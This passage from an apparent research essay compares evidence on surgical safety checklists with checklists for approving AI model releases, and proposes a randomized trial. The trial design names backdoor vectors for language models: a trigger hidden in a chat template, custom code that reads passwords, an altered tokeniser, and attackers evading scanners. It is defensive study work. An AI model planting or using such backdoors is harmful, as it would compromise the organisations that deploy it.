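There is less evidence on whether naming an owner for each check helps. *Investigating Practices and Opportunities for Cross-functional Collaboration around AI Fairness* (2023), a study of 23 practitioners at 17 companies, describes people who go beyond their job descriptions to explain fairness problems to colleagues in other roles. Work that depends on volunteers can stop when they leave, which is a reason to assign it. But the study did not compare teams with and without named owners.

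### What happened in surgery

Surgical checklists have had far more testing. In 2008 the World Health Organization introduced a 19-item list that the surgical team confirms aloud before anaesthesia, before the first cut, and before the patient leaves the operating room. The items include the patient's identity, allergies and antibiotics.

*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) compared 3,733 patients before the checklist was introduced with 3,955 after, at eight hospitals in eight countries. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the complication rate fell from 11.0% to 7.0%. Thousands of hospitals adopted the checklist or expressed interest in it.

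Ontario's health ministry required hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared 109,341 procedures performed before 101 hospitals adopted a checklist with 106,370 performed afterward. The death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The complication rate barely changed, from 3.86% to 3.82%.

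The checklist may still have modestly reduced deaths in Ontario. The 95% confidence interval for the change in the odds of death runs from a 20% fall to a 3% rise, which excludes the near-halving in the earlier study, at least for Ontario's rollout. If the observed fall of 0.06 percentage points in the death rate were real, it would mean about 64 fewer deaths among the 106,370 procedures.

A later review, *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, covers 25 studies of the WHO checklist. Complications fell significantly in 10 of the 20 studies that measured them and rose in one. Deaths fell significantly in four of 18 and rose in one. Only four of the 25 studies used a control group from the same period. Some recent articles are more positive. For example, *Modifiable Perioperative Practices for the Prevention of Postoperative Complications After Cardiac Surgery* links surgical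 checklists to fewer complications and deaths across many kinds of surgery.

### Why the surgical results differ

The study by Haynes and colleagues had no control group, so other changes at the same time may have contributed to the improvement. Staff may also have worked more carefully because they knew researchers were studying them. Haynes and colleagues argue that a general trend was unlikely to produce such a large change within a year. They also found that the improvement did not depend on whether an observer was in the room.

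The results from individual hospitals make the cause harder to identify. The researchers tracked six safety steps, such as giving antibiotics at the right time. At one hospital, staff took all six steps for 94% of patients both before and after the checklist was introduced, yet complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. The six steps cannot explain that fall, but better communication could, since the checklist also required teams to introduce themselves and discuss risks. Staff knowing they were in a study could also explain it.

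At another hospital, the share of patients who received antibiotics correctly rose from 30% to 96%, and surgical infections fell from 20.5% to 3.6%. Much of the benefit there may have come from correcting a single neglected step.

The review found no significant fall in deaths in any study from a developed country, but a fall in 75% of those from developing countries. Hospitals that already take most of the steps on a checklist have less to gain from it. Ontario's patients also faced less danger, since 61% of the procedures were outpatient ones. That lower risk cannot fully explain the result, because the death rate among Ontario's inpatients fell only from 1.71% to 1.58%, which could also be chance.

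**Quality of adoption.** The eight hospitals in the 2009 study each had a local leader, support from management and a visit from the main researchers. Ontario did not require formal team training, although 97 of the 101 hospitals ran an educational programme or made some other special effort. Tartaglia and Matos (2022), in *Surgical safety checklist*, argue that poor implementation reduces the benefit of any safety tool. That is plausible, but it can also be used to explain away any bad result. Researchers can avoid this by deciding in advance what counts as good adoption.

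Ontario's hospitals reported using a surgical safety checklist in at least 98% of operations from mid-2010 onwards. Such reports can be badly wrong. *Compliance with Surgical Safety Checklist completion in the operating room* describes an Ethiopian hospital that reported 100% use, while observers found 40%. *A qualitative study comparing experiences of the surgical safety checklist in hospitals* reports that researchers saw a nurse at one hospital fill in the form from impressions, without speaking to the team.

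Other hospitals do better. In the Swiss hospital described in *Adherence to the WHO surgical safety checklist*, staff read the whole list in 87% of the 72 checks that researchers watched before the first cut. However, staff acknowledged the observers in about a fifth of all the observed situations, so they may have followed the checklist more carefully because they were being watched. Video is less obtrusive, and *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?* reports that in recordings of 45 operations, staff seldom worked through the first set of checks in an orderly way. They prepared equipment at the same time, and people came and went.

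In a Dutch study that Urbach and colleagues cite, deaths fell only among patients whose teams had completed the whole surgical checklist, which happened in 39% of operations. This seems to show that complete use matters, but teams are also less likely to finish the form in a desperate emergency, when the patient is more likely to die. Comparisons of AI models with complete and incomplete checklists will have a similar problem, because teams careful enough to finish a checklist probably also choose safer models.

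### What carries over to model approval

A checklist probably helps most where people now skip an important step. The GitHub study suggests that many developers skip integrity checks, so they may have more to gain than a well-run hospital. A company whose pipeline already blocks unpinned models and pickle files has less to gain.

Box-ticking is easier to detect in model approval than in surgery, because computers can record what someone did. If a developer states that two tools scanned every file, the approver can check the tools' logs. Hospitals need observers or cameras to check whether staff carried out the steps they ticked.

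Who leads the check may also matter. *Attitudes and compliance with the WHO surgical safety checklist* reports that in the three Chinese hospitals where anaesthetists led the checklist, teams completed the surgeons' items better than in those where nurses led it. Three hospitals are too few to be conclusive, but a junior developer might similarly struggle to press a senior product manager for evidence. Giving the approver written authority to stop a release could help.

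Unlike surgical infections, which do not change in response to a hospital's checklist, attackers can read a published security checklist and look for what it omits, much as the attacker behind the Mir2k models worked around scanners. A checklist that works this year may therefore work less well next year, even if every team follows it. Someone has to revise it after new attacks and vary the planted test files.

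A list might also make people less alert to anything outside it. The code review experiment could not test this, because both checklists covered both planted faults. In the survey of 53 practitioners, a loader's safe setting made people much more comfortable, which is a reason to take the possibility seriously.

**Software can do many of the checks.** Once release gates handle the items with a definite answer, most of the remaining items need human judgement. In the experiment, missing knowledge limited reviewers on these same kinds of items. Training one person to read a chat template may help a team more than adding ten questions to the checklist.

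Malicious models are rare, so a company cannot tell from its own incidents whether its checklist works. One that checks 200 files a year might meet one malicious file in about 17 years, if its files resemble the PyTorch and Keras models on Hugging Face. In the surgical study, 11% of patients had complications before hospitals introduced the checklist, so researchers could measure a change in months. Any practical trial of a model checklist therefore has to plant faults.

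### A trial that could settle the question

The most useful trial would compare a checklist with a reminder, because a reminder is cheap and already seems to help. It could work like this:

1. Researchers recruit 68 teams from several companies. Each has a product manager, a developer and a security engineer.
2. They randomly give half the teams the role-based checklists. The other teams receive a written request to look for security problems, with training of the same length, so that extra attention alone cannot explain a difference.
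3. Each team has a day to approve or reject eight model packages for a described use. Two are sound, five have a fault that the checklists cover, and one has a fault that they do not.
4. Assessors who do not know which group a team belongs to score the decisions and the reasons.

All the teams use the same automatic gates, so the planted faults are ones the gates would miss. The five listed faults could be an impostor's account, a licence that forbids the intended use, a trigger in the chat template, custom code that reads passwords, and test results from a different compressed version. The unlisted fault could be an altered tokeniser. Every package is harmless, and the password-reading code finds only fake passwords.

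The number of teams depends on how large a gain the trial needs to detect. Suppose teams with a reminder stop 45% of the listed faults, and a worthwhile checklist would raise that to 65%. For 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about 93 independent decisions:

*n* = 7.85 × (0.45 × 0.55 + 0.65 × 0.35) / (0.65 − 0.45)² ≈ 93

Five decisions by one team are not independent, since a skilled team will tend to get most of them right. If the correlation between them is 0.2, the number of decisions needed in each group grows by a factor of 1 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.8, to about 168. At five decisions per team, that is 34 teams in each group, or 68 teams and about 200 people in all. Detecting a gain of only ten percentage points would take about 280 teams, so a disappointing result from 68 teams would not rule out a small benefit.

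| Measure | How researchers collect it | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Listed faults stopped (main outcome) | The team rejects the package and gives the right reason | Rejecting everything would otherwise earn a perfect score |
| Sound packages rejected | The team's decisions on the two sound packages | A checklist that blocks good models will push people to get round it |
| Unlisted fault stopped | The team's decision on the altered tokeniser | A lower rate with the checklist would suggest that it narrows attention, though 34 decisions per group can give only a rough answer |
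| Checks claimed but not done | A comparison of written answers with computer logs, in the checklist group | This measures box-ticking directly |
| Working hours | Time records for each role | A small gain may not justify a large cost |
| Practice after six months | A script that examines the teams' real code for pinned versions and safe loading settings | People may behave differently once the exercise is over |

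The reminder group would receive the checklists after the six-month measurement. Until then, the researchers would need to keep the checklists from reaching that group, because colleagues share useful documents. For a similar reason, the surgical researchers decided against randomly assigning the checklist to some operating rooms. Using only one team from each department would reduce sharing between the groups.

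A company that has decided to adopt checklists can still measure their effect by introducing them to its departments in random order. *Developing a framework for the ethical design and conduct of pragmatic trials* describes a Norwegian trial that did this with the WHO checklist. Surgical units in two hospitals switched over one after another until all used it. Researchers can compare units that have switched with those still waiting in the same month, which separates the checklist's effect from a general trend.

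The regional ethics committee treated the Norwegian trial as a service improvement and did not require patients' consent. A trial that deceives employees needs more care. Participants in the team trial should know beforehand that some packages contain faults, and managers should not see individual teams' results. Otherwise staff could reasonably treat the exercise as a test of their own performance, and companies would find it harder to recruit volunteers.
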